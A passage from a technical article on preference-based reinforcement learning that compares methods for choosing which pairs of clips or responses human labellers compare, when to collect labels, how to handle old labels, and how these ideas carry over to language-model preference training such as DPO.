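labels for the learned reward to mispredict no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of a person's choices, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the reward model is, and $\zeta$ describes how quickly disagreement shrinks as the surviving reward functions become more accurate. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of labels. Under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels, although the two rules measure different kinds of error.

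The bound depends heavily on correct answers. In the basic method, one wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward function. Xie and colleagues therefore add a conservative version that allows for some wrong answers in each batch. With an allowance of 20%, a reward function can contradict two of ten answers and remain a candidate. Their error rate also applies to a fixed distribution of pairs. If the policy changes and produces different pairs, a reward model that was accurate on the old distribution may be inaccurate on the new one.

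Most of these assumptions do not hold for deep networks in practice. A neural network learns its own features and changes them with every refit, so there is no fixed $V$ to invert. Its VC dimension can be far larger than a budget of a few hundred labels, which makes the bound too loose to plan with. Each call to the routine that finds a good policy for any reward would require a full training run.

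Among common methods, PEBBLE's exploration phase is the closest to exploring first. It spreads out the first queries, but a humanoid won't learn to run in about 10,000 steps of seeking novelty, so the initial pool contains no running to compare. The guarantees for exploring first assume that exploration can reach whatever the best policy will do. Christiano and colleagues' agents that got all their labels at the start of training failed because the labelled segments lacked that behaviour. On a hard control task, the agent can't produce some of the relevant segments until it has learned more.

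## Picking which pairs to show the labeller

Even a small candidate pool contains far more pairs than anyone can label. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps hold about 45 million pairs of 50-step segments. Most programs therefore draw a batch of random pairs, score each one, and show the labeller the highest-scoring pairs. Researchers disagree about what the score should measure and how much difference it makes.

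### The rules compared in B-Pref

Uniform choice needs no score because the program shows random pairs from the pool. The other rules in *B-Pref* select from a random batch.

Ensemble disagreement and entropy both favour pairs whose answer is hard to predict. The disagreement score is the variance of the reward models' predictions. Entropy needs only one prediction, the probability $p$ that the labeller will prefer the first clip:

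$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

It peaks at one bit when $p$ is 0.5. The table applies both rules to four pairs, and the entropy column uses the average of the three predictions:

| Pair | Three models' predictions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.135 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |

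The two rules differ most on B. All three models give it roughly even odds, so its entropy is as high as A's but its variance is almost zero. If B's clips really are equally good, even odds is the right prediction and a label will teach the models little. Feng and colleagues criticise entropy because it favours pairs that are inherently hard to call as well as pairs the models haven't learned about yet.

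The name "entropy-based" can also cause confusion, because Ni and colleagues use it for a rule that picks segments whose states are far apart and doesn't use predicted answers.

Coverage spreads the queries out without using the predictions. The program joins all the states in a pair's two clips into one vector. It then chooses pairs one at a time, trying to keep every pair in the batch close to a chosen one. Two hybrid rules first shortlist pairs by disagreement or entropy, then apply coverage to the shortlist.

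Lee and colleagues tested these rules with PEBBLE on a four-legged walking task, with ten runs each and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Disagreement and entropy did best. The coverage rules took longer to compute than uniform choice and did no better, possibly because distance between states is a poor guide to how informative a label will be. For example, a robot can fall over in hundreds of ways that are far apart in state space but equally bad.

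Lee and colleagues also used a scripted teacher that declares a tie if the two clips' total rewards differ by less than 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length. Disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other rules, yet agents trained with them did better. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how informative uncertain pairs are, but they ran the comparison on only one task.

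### How much the ranking adds

Other experiments give less support to choosing pairs by uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues tried choosing pairs at random instead of by disagreement between reward predictors, using 700 scripted labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. They found that choosing by disagreement had worsened performance on some tasks. They call the variance between predictions a crude approximation, and would ideally rank pairs by the expected value of the information in the label.

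Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, compared choosing pairs uniformly with choosing them by entropy on a simulated running task, where two teachers had different priorities for the robot. Entropy was consistently but only slightly better over five runs. Clip length made more difference. With the same number of queries, agents trained with 50-step clips ended up performing better than those trained with 35-step clips or single steps.

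Hu and colleagues blame such weak results on a pool full of behaviour the agent no longer produces. QPA's success with random choice from a recent window fits this explanation, but the 2017 result doesn't, because Christiano and colleagues already drew their candidates from the latest training trajectories.

LEMUR's results also fit poorly with Hu and colleagues' explanation. Every query on the running task came from 100,000 steps of exploration before main training, yet the agents achieved over 90% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. That much exploration probably included some running, but it wouldn't include a harder skill.

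Ranking can matter a great deal even when the pool never changes. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents from a fixed dataset and compared its full selection rule with a simpler one. The full rule raised the success rate from 61% to 78% on a dial-turning task and from 49% to 68% on a sweeping task.

The choice of pool could plausibly explain why ranking added little in some locomotion experiments, but it isn't a general explanation. Separating the two effects would require testing both random and uncertainty-based ranking on both the recent and the full pool, which none of these experiments did.

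### Why uncertain pairs can be hard to judge

An ensemble may disagree about a pair simply because the two clips are about equally good. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, show this with a short proposition. They assume that each reward model estimates a segment's total reward with a random error, that the errors are independent, and that their standard deviation $c$ is the same for every segment. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two true totals, the variance of the predicted preferences is approximately

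$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

This is largest when $\Delta$ is zero and falls as the gap widens. Suppose three models' estimates of the gap are off by −1, 0 and +1:

| True gap | Predicted probabilities | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.009 |
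| 4 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.0003 |

The models make the same errors in every row, but the variance is about 120 times higher for the tie than for the gap of 4. The Bradley-Terry curve is steep near even odds and flat near certainty, so an error of 1 changes the prediction much more when the clips are evenly matched.

People find evenly matched clips hard to judge. In S-EPOA's labelling test, the researchers labelled 60 pairs at each of several gaps in true reward, and their answers matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. In a similar test for CLARIFY, labellers could skip unclear pairs. They skipped more often when the gap was small, and the answers they gave were less accurate.

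But the gap in true reward is only a rough measure of how hard a pair is to judge, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most labellers preferred the clip with the lower total reward, even though the screen displayed both totals.

CLARIFY's experiments also include a scripted teacher that skips a pair if the totals are too close. The table gives the share of pairs it could answer. OPRL is a method that ranks by disagreement, and the baseline presumably chooses at random:

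| Task | OPRL | Baseline | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn | 32% | 47% | 76% |
| Hammer | 13% | 50% | 63% |
| Sweep-into | 26% | 37% | 69% |
| Walker-walk | 16% | 36% | 47% |

Disagreement produced fewer clear pairs than the baseline on all four tasks, as the proposition predicts.

The proposition's assumptions limit where it applies, because reward models usually make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour. If the three estimates were off by −5, 0 and +5 for an unfamiliar pair with a gap of 4, the variance would be 0.116, about three times that of the tie in the table. Choosing pairs by disagreement can therefore still find behaviour that is unfamiliar to the models. It starts to favour ties once the models' errors are about the same size across the pool.

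A model's errors on two clips also aren't independent when the clips are nearly identical. Each model misjudges both by almost the same amount, so the errors cancel and every model predicts even odds. Such a pair scores low on disagreement but has the highest possible entropy. The ties that disagreement favours are between clips that the models represent differently but that are about equally good.

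Pairs with similar total scores are more common in a pool of recent segments, because one policy produced nearly all of them. Suppose a labeller can't separate segments whose totals differ by less than 2.5. If the totals in a large pool are spread evenly from 0 to 50, about 10% of random pairs are that close. If the current policy's segments are spread evenly from 35 to 45, about 44% are. Selecting pairs by uncertainty could raise that share further. Driss and colleagues partly avoid this problem by drawing segments from several policies.

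When two segments are almost equally good, forcing the labeller to choose trains the reward model to exaggerate the difference between them. Letting the labeller declare a tie is an easy safeguard against this. On the four-legged task in *B-Pref*, agents did better with a scripted teacher that declared ties than with one that always picked the better segment.

### Looking for pairs that people can tell apart

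S-EPOA makes clips more distinct by taking them from different skills. Before any labelling, the agent trains a policy with an extra input $z$, the skill, and earns a bonus for making each skill's behaviour recognisable. Another network, $R(z)$, predicts the total reward of each skill's trajectories. The program then scores each pair by

$$I = \left(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\right)\left(1 + \mathrm{Var}(P)\right)$$

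where $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ is the ensemble disagreement, and both the difference and the variance are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the maximum variance but a difference of only 0.1 scores 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. A pair with half that variance and a difference of 0.8 scores 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7, so the program prefers it.

Mu and colleagues tested this with a scripted teacher that answers at random when the returns of the two whole trajectories are close. Compared with choosing pairs by disagreement, this approach raised the share of pairs the teacher could tell apart from 33% to 48% on Cheetah-run and from 24% to 46% on Walker-run. On the two four-legged tasks, the share rose by only two or three percentage points.

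S-EPOA also trained better agents than PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE in most of the tests, but pair selection explains only part of the improvement. S-EPOA takes between 500,000 and a million steps to learn the skills, while PEBBLE explores for 9,000 steps. On Quadruped-run, this pretraining improved results considerably even when pairs were selected by ordinary disagreement, and the new selection rule improved them further. S-EPOA also did better with a teacher that never made mistakes, so clearer questions can't fully explain its advantage.

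CLARIFY learns from the labellers' skips instead. It trains a network that places segments far apart if people could choose between them and close together if they couldn't. CLARIFY favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and from those it picks the pairs with the most disagreement.

In a test on Walker-walk with real labellers, Mu and colleagues collected 100 answers in each of three runs per method:

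| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's score | 421 ± 52 | 266 ± 34 |
| Pairs the labellers could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |

This is only one task, but the results support the idea that clearer pairs lead to better labels and better agents. But clarity alone isn't enough. The simpler rule that did badly on the dial-turning and sweeping tasks chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, and Mu and colleagues suspect its queries were too similar to one another.

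### DUO's filters

Once DUO has sampled trajectories by likelihood and paired their segments at random, it narrows down the pairs in three steps.

The program first removes every pair for which all the reward models predict the same winner. Of the four pairs in the first table, this would remove C and D. It then ranks the rest by the difference between the highest and lowest prediction, which is 0.90 for A and 0.04 for B.

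Feng and colleagues chose the interval because it has a firm theoretical basis and works with small ensembles. With DUO's three models, however, ranking by the interval is almost the same as ranking by variance. The two measures can order two queries differently only if the smaller interval is at least 87% of the larger.

The interval also favours ties as much as the variance does. In the example with errors of −1, 0 and +1, it shrinks from 0.46 for a tie to 0.04 for a gap of 4. The filter for unanimous predictions would remove the pairs with gaps of 2 and 4. DUO's rule is therefore better than entropy at avoiding pairs like B, but it doesn't solve the problem that S-EPOA addresses.

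The last step removes queries that would teach the reward model much the same thing. For each query, the program subtracts one clip's predicted rewards from the other's, step by step. With three-step clips, the results might be:

| Query | Difference at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.0, 0.0, 1.2 |

The k-means clustering algorithm groups similar lists, and the labeller sees only the query nearest the centre of each group. Here queries 1 and 2 would probably share a group, so the labeller would see just one of them. The program adds groups until another one hardly improves the fit, so DUO's sessions vary in length.

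Comparing predicted rewards avoids the weakness of *B-Pref*'s coverage rule, because falls that look different but are equally bad end up close together. But if the reward model wrongly predicts the same rewards for two kinds of behaviour, the program may treat questions about them as duplicates.

The complete method mostly did better than QPA, and it beat PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN on every task except Door-open. It still beat most of the other methods when Feng and colleagues halved the number of labels on two tasks.

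Feng and colleagues also asked one person, who already knew the task, to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The person answered 150 queries for each method. In ten trials after training, the DUO agent succeeded every time, while the PEBBLE agent hardly even stood up. This is encouraging, but a test with one labeller can't show how typical the result is, or which of DUO's steps was responsible.

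### Pairs with different movements

Ni and colleagues' SENIOR selects pairs without using the reward model at all. An ensemble may be uncertain about a clip in which a robot arm barely moves, but a labeller can learn little from watching it. SENIOR's program therefore draws random pairs from the replay buffer and scores the motion in each:

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p \in \sigma^0} \hat f_{\sigma^0}(p) + \sum_{p \in \sigma^1} \hat f_{\sigma^1}(p)}$$

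Here $p$ is the position of the arm's tip at one step, and $\hat f_\sigma(p)$ is how densely the positions in clip $\sigma$ cluster around it. If the arm stays still, the positions are close together, so the density is high and $m$ is low. The program keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

For each of those pairs, it then finds the direction in which each clip's positions vary most and computes the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The labeller sees the pairs with the lowest cosines.

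The direction score may be flawed because the calculation finds a line, and which end of it counts as forwards is arbitrary. Two arms moving the same way could therefore score −1 unless the code corrects for this. Using each arm's displacement from the start of the clip to the end would avoid the problem.

On six robot-arm tasks, adding SENIOR raised the average success rate after a million steps from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for MRN. These gains include the effect of SENIOR's exploration bonus as well as its selection rule. With MRN, the rule and the bonus each helped on their own, and using both led to the fastest learning. Selection accounted for most of the gain on the door-locking task, while exploration mattered more on the handle-pressing task.

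Ni and colleagues designed the rule to make comparisons easier for people, but all the labels came from a scripted teacher, for which every pair is equally easy. The improvement must therefore have another cause, perhaps that clips with more movement are more relevant to the task. Their experiments on a physical arm measured how well the trained policies worked and involved no human labelling. The rule would also suit some tasks badly, such as standing still, where the most useful clips may be the ones it discards.

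Pairs that show different movements can also be hard to judge. One clip may show an arm reaching for a door handle and the other an arm pulling the door open. A labeller can easily tell them apart but may not know which is better, because they show different stages of the task. Luan and colleagues tested for this by having labellers decide, for 50 pairs per task, whether both clips showed the same stage. They shuffled the pairs so that the labellers didn't know which algorithm had chosen them. A similar blind test, with labellers choosing the better clip or skipping the pair, could establish whether SENIOR's pairs are easier to judge.

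## When to ask for labels, and what to do with old ones

A well-chosen pair starts to go out of date as soon as the labeller answers, because the reward model uses the label for the rest of training while the policy keeps changing. For the two-legged robots, QPA takes segments from the last 10,000 steps and holds a labelling session every 20,000 steps. The newest labelled segments are therefore about 5,000 steps old on average just after a session and about 25,000 just before the next, with an average of 15,000 over the interval. Halving the window would reduce that average to 12,500 steps, while halving the interval would reduce it to 10,000, so holding sessions more often can matter more than narrowing the window.

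Slow answers make the labels even older if the agent trains while it waits. In PEBBLE's algorithm the agent pauses until the answers arrive, but Christiano's agents kept training. At 4 seconds per answer, 100 queries take almost seven minutes. An agent that trains at 100 steps a second would complete 40,000 steps in that time, more than the 30,000 between QPA's sessions with the four-legged robot.

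### The first batch

The first labels have to come before the agent has learned anything about the task. Christiano and colleagues used segments from an untrained policy for these labels. For Atari games, they collected 500 comparisons this way, about 9% of the total, and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before the agent began to learn. They did this to reduce the risk that an agent trained on near-random rewards would get stuck in a bad policy.

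PEBBLE's exploration phase gives people better clips to compare in the first batch than random movement would. Lee and colleagues also added this phase to their on-policy baseline, which then did better on the four-legged and two-legged walking tasks. The baseline can't learn from stored exploration steps, so its improvement must have come from more informative early clips, a more capable starting policy, or both. PEBBLE keeps both the policy and the stored steps from this phase. It replaces the Q-function, the network that estimates the value of each action in each state, because the old one had learned to predict novelty.

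### Regular sessions or a falling rate

After the first batch, Christiano and colleagues let the labelling rate fall as training went on, which they call label annealing. On the robot tasks, the rate after $T$ steps was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its query rate, which is proportional to $2\times10^6/(T+2\times10^6)$ after $T$ steps, as falling by about half each time the number of steps doubles. This is accurate only when $T$ is well above two million. The rate falls by a third between two and four million steps, and by almost half between 20 and 40 million. For Atari the constant was five million instead of two million, so the rate fell more slowly. The aim was to have a good reward model from the start and still have labels left for new states the agent would reach later.

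The table shows how different schedules would divide 700 labels over a run of ten million steps. In the two middle rows, a quarter of the labels are for segments from the untrained policy, as in the 2017 robot tasks.

| Schedule | Untrained policy | Steps 0–2 million | 2–6 million | 6–10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First batch, then a falling rate | 175 | 203 | 203 | 119 |
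| First batch, then an even rate | 175 | 105 | 210 | 210 |
| Even rate throughout | 0 | 140 | 280 | 280 |

With the falling rate, the reward model has 378 labels after two million steps, compared with 140 at an even rate. This suits a robot whose gait changes most early in training, but it suits an arm that first grasps a door handle after six million steps much less well. Only 119 labels would be left for everything the arm does with the handle, fewer than were used on the untrained policy's flailing.

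People don't keep to such a schedule exactly. Christiano's contractors worked at uneven rates, and one departed from the plan, which made the hopping robot's progress irregular. Christiano and colleagues suspect that uneven labelling also concentrated labels on narrow parts of the state space, which may be one reason human labels were often less useful than scripted ones on Atari.

PEBBLE and its successors instead use labelling sessions at fixed intervals. On the two-legged tasks, Lee and colleagues asked for a tenth of the budget every 20,000 steps, so labelling ended after about 200,000 steps whether the budget was 400 or 1,400 labels. On most of their robot-arm tasks, they asked for 64 labels every 2,400 steps, so a budget of 2,500 labels ran out after about 94,000 steps and one of 10,000 after about 375,000. Agents with larger budgets on these tasks therefore also got labels on later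 behaviour, which may explain some of their advantage.

There is little evidence about the best interval between labelling sessions. Hu and colleagues varied the frequency of sessions on Walker-walk, and QPA outperformed PEBBLE and SURF at every frequency they tried. The advantage of recent segments evidently doesn't depend on a particular interval, at least on that task, but a comparison between methods doesn't show which interval works best.

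The worry about stopping too soon is better supported. On the two four-legged tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ran out. When Hu and colleagues gave QPA more labels, spread over all of training, it again often learned faster than the agent trained on the true reward, and it ended with a higher score on Quadruped-run. The test changed both the number of labels and their timing, so the extra labels may account for much of this result. Even so, saving a few labelling sessions for late in the run seems sensible, because nobody can correct a mistake in the reward model after the last session.

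### Old labels and new rewards

Reusing an old label, unlike labelling an old segment, requires no new human judgement. Old labels also remain valid as the robot improves. If someone preferred a clumsy step to a fall, the step is still the better of the two, even if the person would now call both poor. Programs therefore normally keep all the labels and refit the reward model to the whole set.

*DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching skills to robots, keeps its labels even though it starts a new policy in every round. It trains that policy until the reward converges, then asks a person to compare it with a policy from an earlier round, favouring earlier policies that look easy to tell apart from the new one. It adds each answer to its labelled set and never repeats a pair of policies. Every query therefore compares new behaviour with old, which sampling from a recent window doesn't guarantee.

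The steps in the replay buffer need more attention than the labels, because each step stores a predicted reward that later labels may contradict. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.6 for rolling along the floor, and a later one gives 0.1. Unless the program updates the stored rewards, the agent will keep learning from old steps that rolling is worth 0.6 and from new ones that it is worth 0.1.

PEBBLE avoids this by recomputing the stored rewards after each refit, which the paper calls relabelling. The term can mislead, because this step involves no human labelling and doesn't change the comparisons. Lee and colleagues found that relabelling significantly improved performance on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 labels.

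Relabelling corrects the stored rewards at once, but the Q-function takes longer to adjust. It learned its estimates from the old rewards, and each estimate depends partly on the estimate for the next state, so a correction takes many updates to reach earlier states. Relabelling also applies any new error in the reward model to all the stored data. If a refit overrates sliding, every stored slide gets too high a reward, including those from long before, when the agent still slid.

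Old labels are still useful to an off-policy agent because much of its training data shows old behaviour, and the rewards for that behaviour depend on the reward model's predictions. A label on an early fall may do little to improve predictions for the current gait, but it helps keep the rewards accurate for the early falls that the agent still trains on.

### Training more often on recent steps

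A reward model fitted to recent segments should be most accurate on recent behaviour, but ordinary replay samples steps uniformly from the whole buffer. After 200,000 steps, the last 10,000 make up only 5% of the buffer. Hu and colleagues designed QPA's hybrid experience replay to give the Q-function enough updates in the region where people had just given labels. It takes half of each training batch from the recent window and half from the whole buffer.

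On simulated locomotion tasks, they tested three values of the share drawn from the window. The middle column shows what each share would mean for their batches of 1,024 steps after 200,000 steps of training. It includes the few recent steps drawn from the whole buffer.

| Share from the window | Recent steps per batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 51 | Worse than the usual setting |
| 0.5 | about 538 | QPA's usual setting |
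| 0.8 | about 829 | Close to the usual setting |

Increasing the number of recent steps from 51 to 538 helped, but increasing it further to 829 made little difference, so the exact share seems unimportant once recent steps are well represented. A share of 1 would be riskier because the agent would learn only from its last ten trajectories and lose most of the benefit of a replay buffer.

QPA returns to ordinary replay after the last labelling session, likely because the recent window keeps moving with the policy, away from the newest labels. The rewards for the latest steps then gradually become the least certain.

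### How early labels come to dominate

PEBBLE starts each refit of its reward model from the existing weights, so early labels accumulate more training updates than later ones. Suppose there are ten sessions of ten labels, and each refit makes the same number of updates on labels drawn at random from the set so far. By the end, the program has used a label from the first session about 29 times as often as one from the last. The early label was in all ten refits, starting when the set had only ten labels, while the late one was in a single refit with 99 others.

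A network trained on few labels can also overfit them. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a label of (1, 0) sets the target probability at exactly 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reaching that target requires an infinite gap between the two segments' total rewards. Each further pass over the label therefore widens the gap, long after the model ranks the segments correctly.

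The agent makes these errors worse. If the reward model overrates a lunging movement, the error builds up in the value estimates and draws the policy towards lunging. The Q-function may also give unrealistic values to actions that the buffer doesn't contain, and training passes those values back to earlier states. More labels on lunging would correct the reward model, but by then it may have fitted its early labels so tightly that it responds slowly to new ones.

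One remedy is to drop old labels. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000, so that new labels would have enough influence when they reflected a change in behaviour. If a run of 50 million steps followed their schedule exactly, the last labels from the untrained policy would be gone after about 16 million steps. At the end of the run, the oldest remaining label would date from about step eight million. The robot tasks used at most 1,400 labels, so they never reached the limit.

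Their tests of individual components didn't include this rule, so its effect is unclear. It also suits their on-policy agents better than it would suit PEBBLE's, because an on-policy agent never trains on old steps again and can do without accurate rewards for them until it returns to the old behaviour.

Dropping labels is hard to justify when there are only a few hundred. Giving old labels less weight can waste almost as much information. If a label's weight halved with every session, 100 labels collected evenly over ten sessions would produce a fit about as noisy as one based on 30 equally weighted labels. A much slower decay, or drawing the newest labels somewhat more often during each refit, would lose less.

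### Softer labels and cautious values

Bai and colleagues leave the labels in place and limit how hard each one can pull. Their method, SEER, replaces (1, 0) with $(1-\lambda, \lambda)$, a technique called label smoothing. The best-fitting gap between the two total rewards is then finite:

$$\log \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the gap is about 2.2. If the model predicts a larger gap, training narrows it. Under Christiano's assumption that people answer at random one time in ten, training would still widen the gap, though only very weakly once the model is confident. Smoothing treats old and new labels alike, so it doesn't remove the early labels' head start, but it does limit how far they can widen the gap.

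SEER also makes a second, more cautious estimate of each action's value. With discrete actions, this estimate is based only on actions the agent has already taken in the next state. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the agent has tried two actions, with estimated values of 3 and 5. The Q-function also assigns a value of 9 to an action the agent has never tried there. The ordinary estimate for the first action is $1 + 0.99 \times 9 = 9.91$, and the cautious one is $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. SEER then penalises the policy for straying too far from the actions that the cautious estimate favours.

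The cautious estimate helps avoid overvaluing actions the agent has never taken, but it doesn't correct a wrong reward for an action the agent has taken. If the agent has often lunged and the reward model overrates lunging, the cautious estimate will also be too high. SEER did better than PEBBLE, SURF and MRN, most clearly when labels were scarce, and its value estimates were more accurate than PEBBLE's. We would expect these results if overfitting and inflated values are a large part of the problem with small label budgets.

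### Starting the networks again

A more drastic remedy is to discard what a network has learned and keep the data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on a growing store of experience tend to overfit to the earliest part and ignore useful evidence that comes later. At regular intervals, they gave the last layers of the agent's networks new random weights and left the replay buffer untouched. This consistently improved performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

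Nikishin and colleagues also concluded that an agent may never recover from severe overfitting, even though the data it has collected are good enough to learn from. This supports keeping old experience. Their experiments showed that resets can help an agent that learns from stored steps, but the reward came from the environment, so they did not test whether resets help a reward model that learns from a few hundred comparisons.

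PoLiCER, Heo et al.'s method that samples queries by policy likelihood, extends resets to the reward model. It resets a reward model and its Q-function together, with the timing based on the Q-function's outputs rather than a fixed schedule.

There is a good reason to reset the reward model and the Q-function together. A new Q-function trained on the old reward model would learn the same inflated values again, and if only the reward model were reset, the old Q-function's inflated estimates would take time to fade. If the program keeps all the labels, the new reward model also trains on them together, rather than starting with those from the first session.

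It is difficult to decide when to trigger a reset. Estimated values should rise as an agent improves, so a high Q-value may mean that the agent is overestimating its behaviour or that the behaviour has become good. If the behaviour has become good, a reset throws away useful learning, and the agent may perform worse for a while as the networks recover. Resetting on a fixed schedule removes the need to tell the two cases apart, but some of the resets will be unnecessary.

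## Stored versus newly sampled responses in language-model training

Developers who train language models on preferences have to make a similar choice. A person, or a judge model standing in for one, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The developer can take the responses from a stored dataset or sample them from the model as it is now. The terms correspond roughly as follows:

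| Control task | Language model |
|---|---|
| Segment | Response |
| State in which the segment starts | Prompt |
| Old trajectories | Stored preference dataset |
| Fresh rollout | Response sampled from the current model |

Papers on language models call newly sampled responses on-policy and stored ones off-policy, but usage varies. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) also counts responses from the model's starting version as on-policy, even though training then changes the model.

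### How language models differ from robots

A language model can generate a dozen responses to a prompt with no robot to reset, so labels are usually much scarcer than candidate responses. The two responses being compared also answer the same prompt, whereas Christiano and colleagues' clips mostly began in different situations. Training also usually penalizes moving away from the starting model, so early responses tend to stay relevant for longer than clips from early in a robot's training. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the current model's responses.

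The biggest difference is who produced the stored data. A replay buffer holds the agent's own past behaviour, which is mostly worse than its present behaviour. Several of the experiments below use UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 60,000 prompts and responses from many models, from GPT-4 to small open ones. Some of these responses are much better than anything the model in training could write.

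Many of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_0$. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice has risen only from 50% to 53%, so the model must change much more to fit the label.

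A reward model can score unlabelled responses, so old labels can still guide the language model when it starts to produce new kinds of responses. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't use the language model's new responses, so the source of the preference pairs matters more.

### From rounds of labelling to fixed datasets and back

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Anthropic's 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant with the first use of repeated rounds of labelling and training, each starting with responses from the latest model. The early data contained few high-scoring responses, and Anthropic's researchers wanted to correct reward models that were unreliable on them. Meta also collected preferences in rounds for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023.

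DPO made it easy to skip the rounds of new sampling and train on a fixed dataset. In 2024, groups led by Tang and Tajwar tested how this affected performance. Li and Khashabi report that Tang's group found on-policy data better, though the gap was smallest on general chat queries. Li and Khashabi consider the controlled setting that Tajwar's group used too different from real language-model training to settle the question.

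### The coverage argument

Theorists explain the advantage of new responses by how well the model that writes them covers the model that training is trying to reach. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a coverage coefficient, which for a single prompt is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\, \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability that the target model writes response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the sampling model does. The coefficient is 1 if the two models are identical and grows when the sampling model rarely writes what the target often writes, so a lower number means better coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

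| Response | Target | Starting model | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Correct but rambling | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Correct and clear | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| **Coverage coefficient** | 1 | 49.5 | 1.8 |

If the program samples two responses from the starting model, the labeller has a 2% chance of seeing the clear one. After one round of training, the chance is 51%. Each round makes the next round's labels more informative, without any special exploration.

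*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for DPO, using a related coverage measure, $C$, based on the features of responses. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, a learner trained only on the starting model's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. A learner that samples new responses each round needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the start. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first learner needs 100,000 labels and the second about 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

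The proof assumes a simple model with fixed features, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and rounds large enough to improve poor coverage. If the first batch is too small to contain any good responses, resampling won't help. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the best schedule has large batches early, while coverage is poor, and another large batch at the end for precision. Christiano and colleagues' falling labelling rate provides the large early batches but not the large final one.

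Kim and colleagues also analyse a mixture that draws half of its samples from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to make the responses as usefully varied as possible. This mixture needs only two rounds, and the number of labels no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. As in Proximal Policy Exploration's mixture for control tasks, the second half adds variety rather than old behaviour. Computing the fixed distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, so the method isn't ready to use on a large model.

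The penalty for moving away from the starting model also improves coverage. Suppose two responses are almost equally good. Without the penalty, a model that always writes the second is nearly optimal, yet the labeller never sees the first. The penalty forces a near-optimal model to keep some of the starting model's variety. Huang and colleagues turn this into a bound in which coverage improves as the model's penalised score rises. But the bound's constant is enormous, nearly 500 million when the largest possible reward is 1 and the penalty's weight is 0.1, so the bound shows the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size.

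### Stored, new or both

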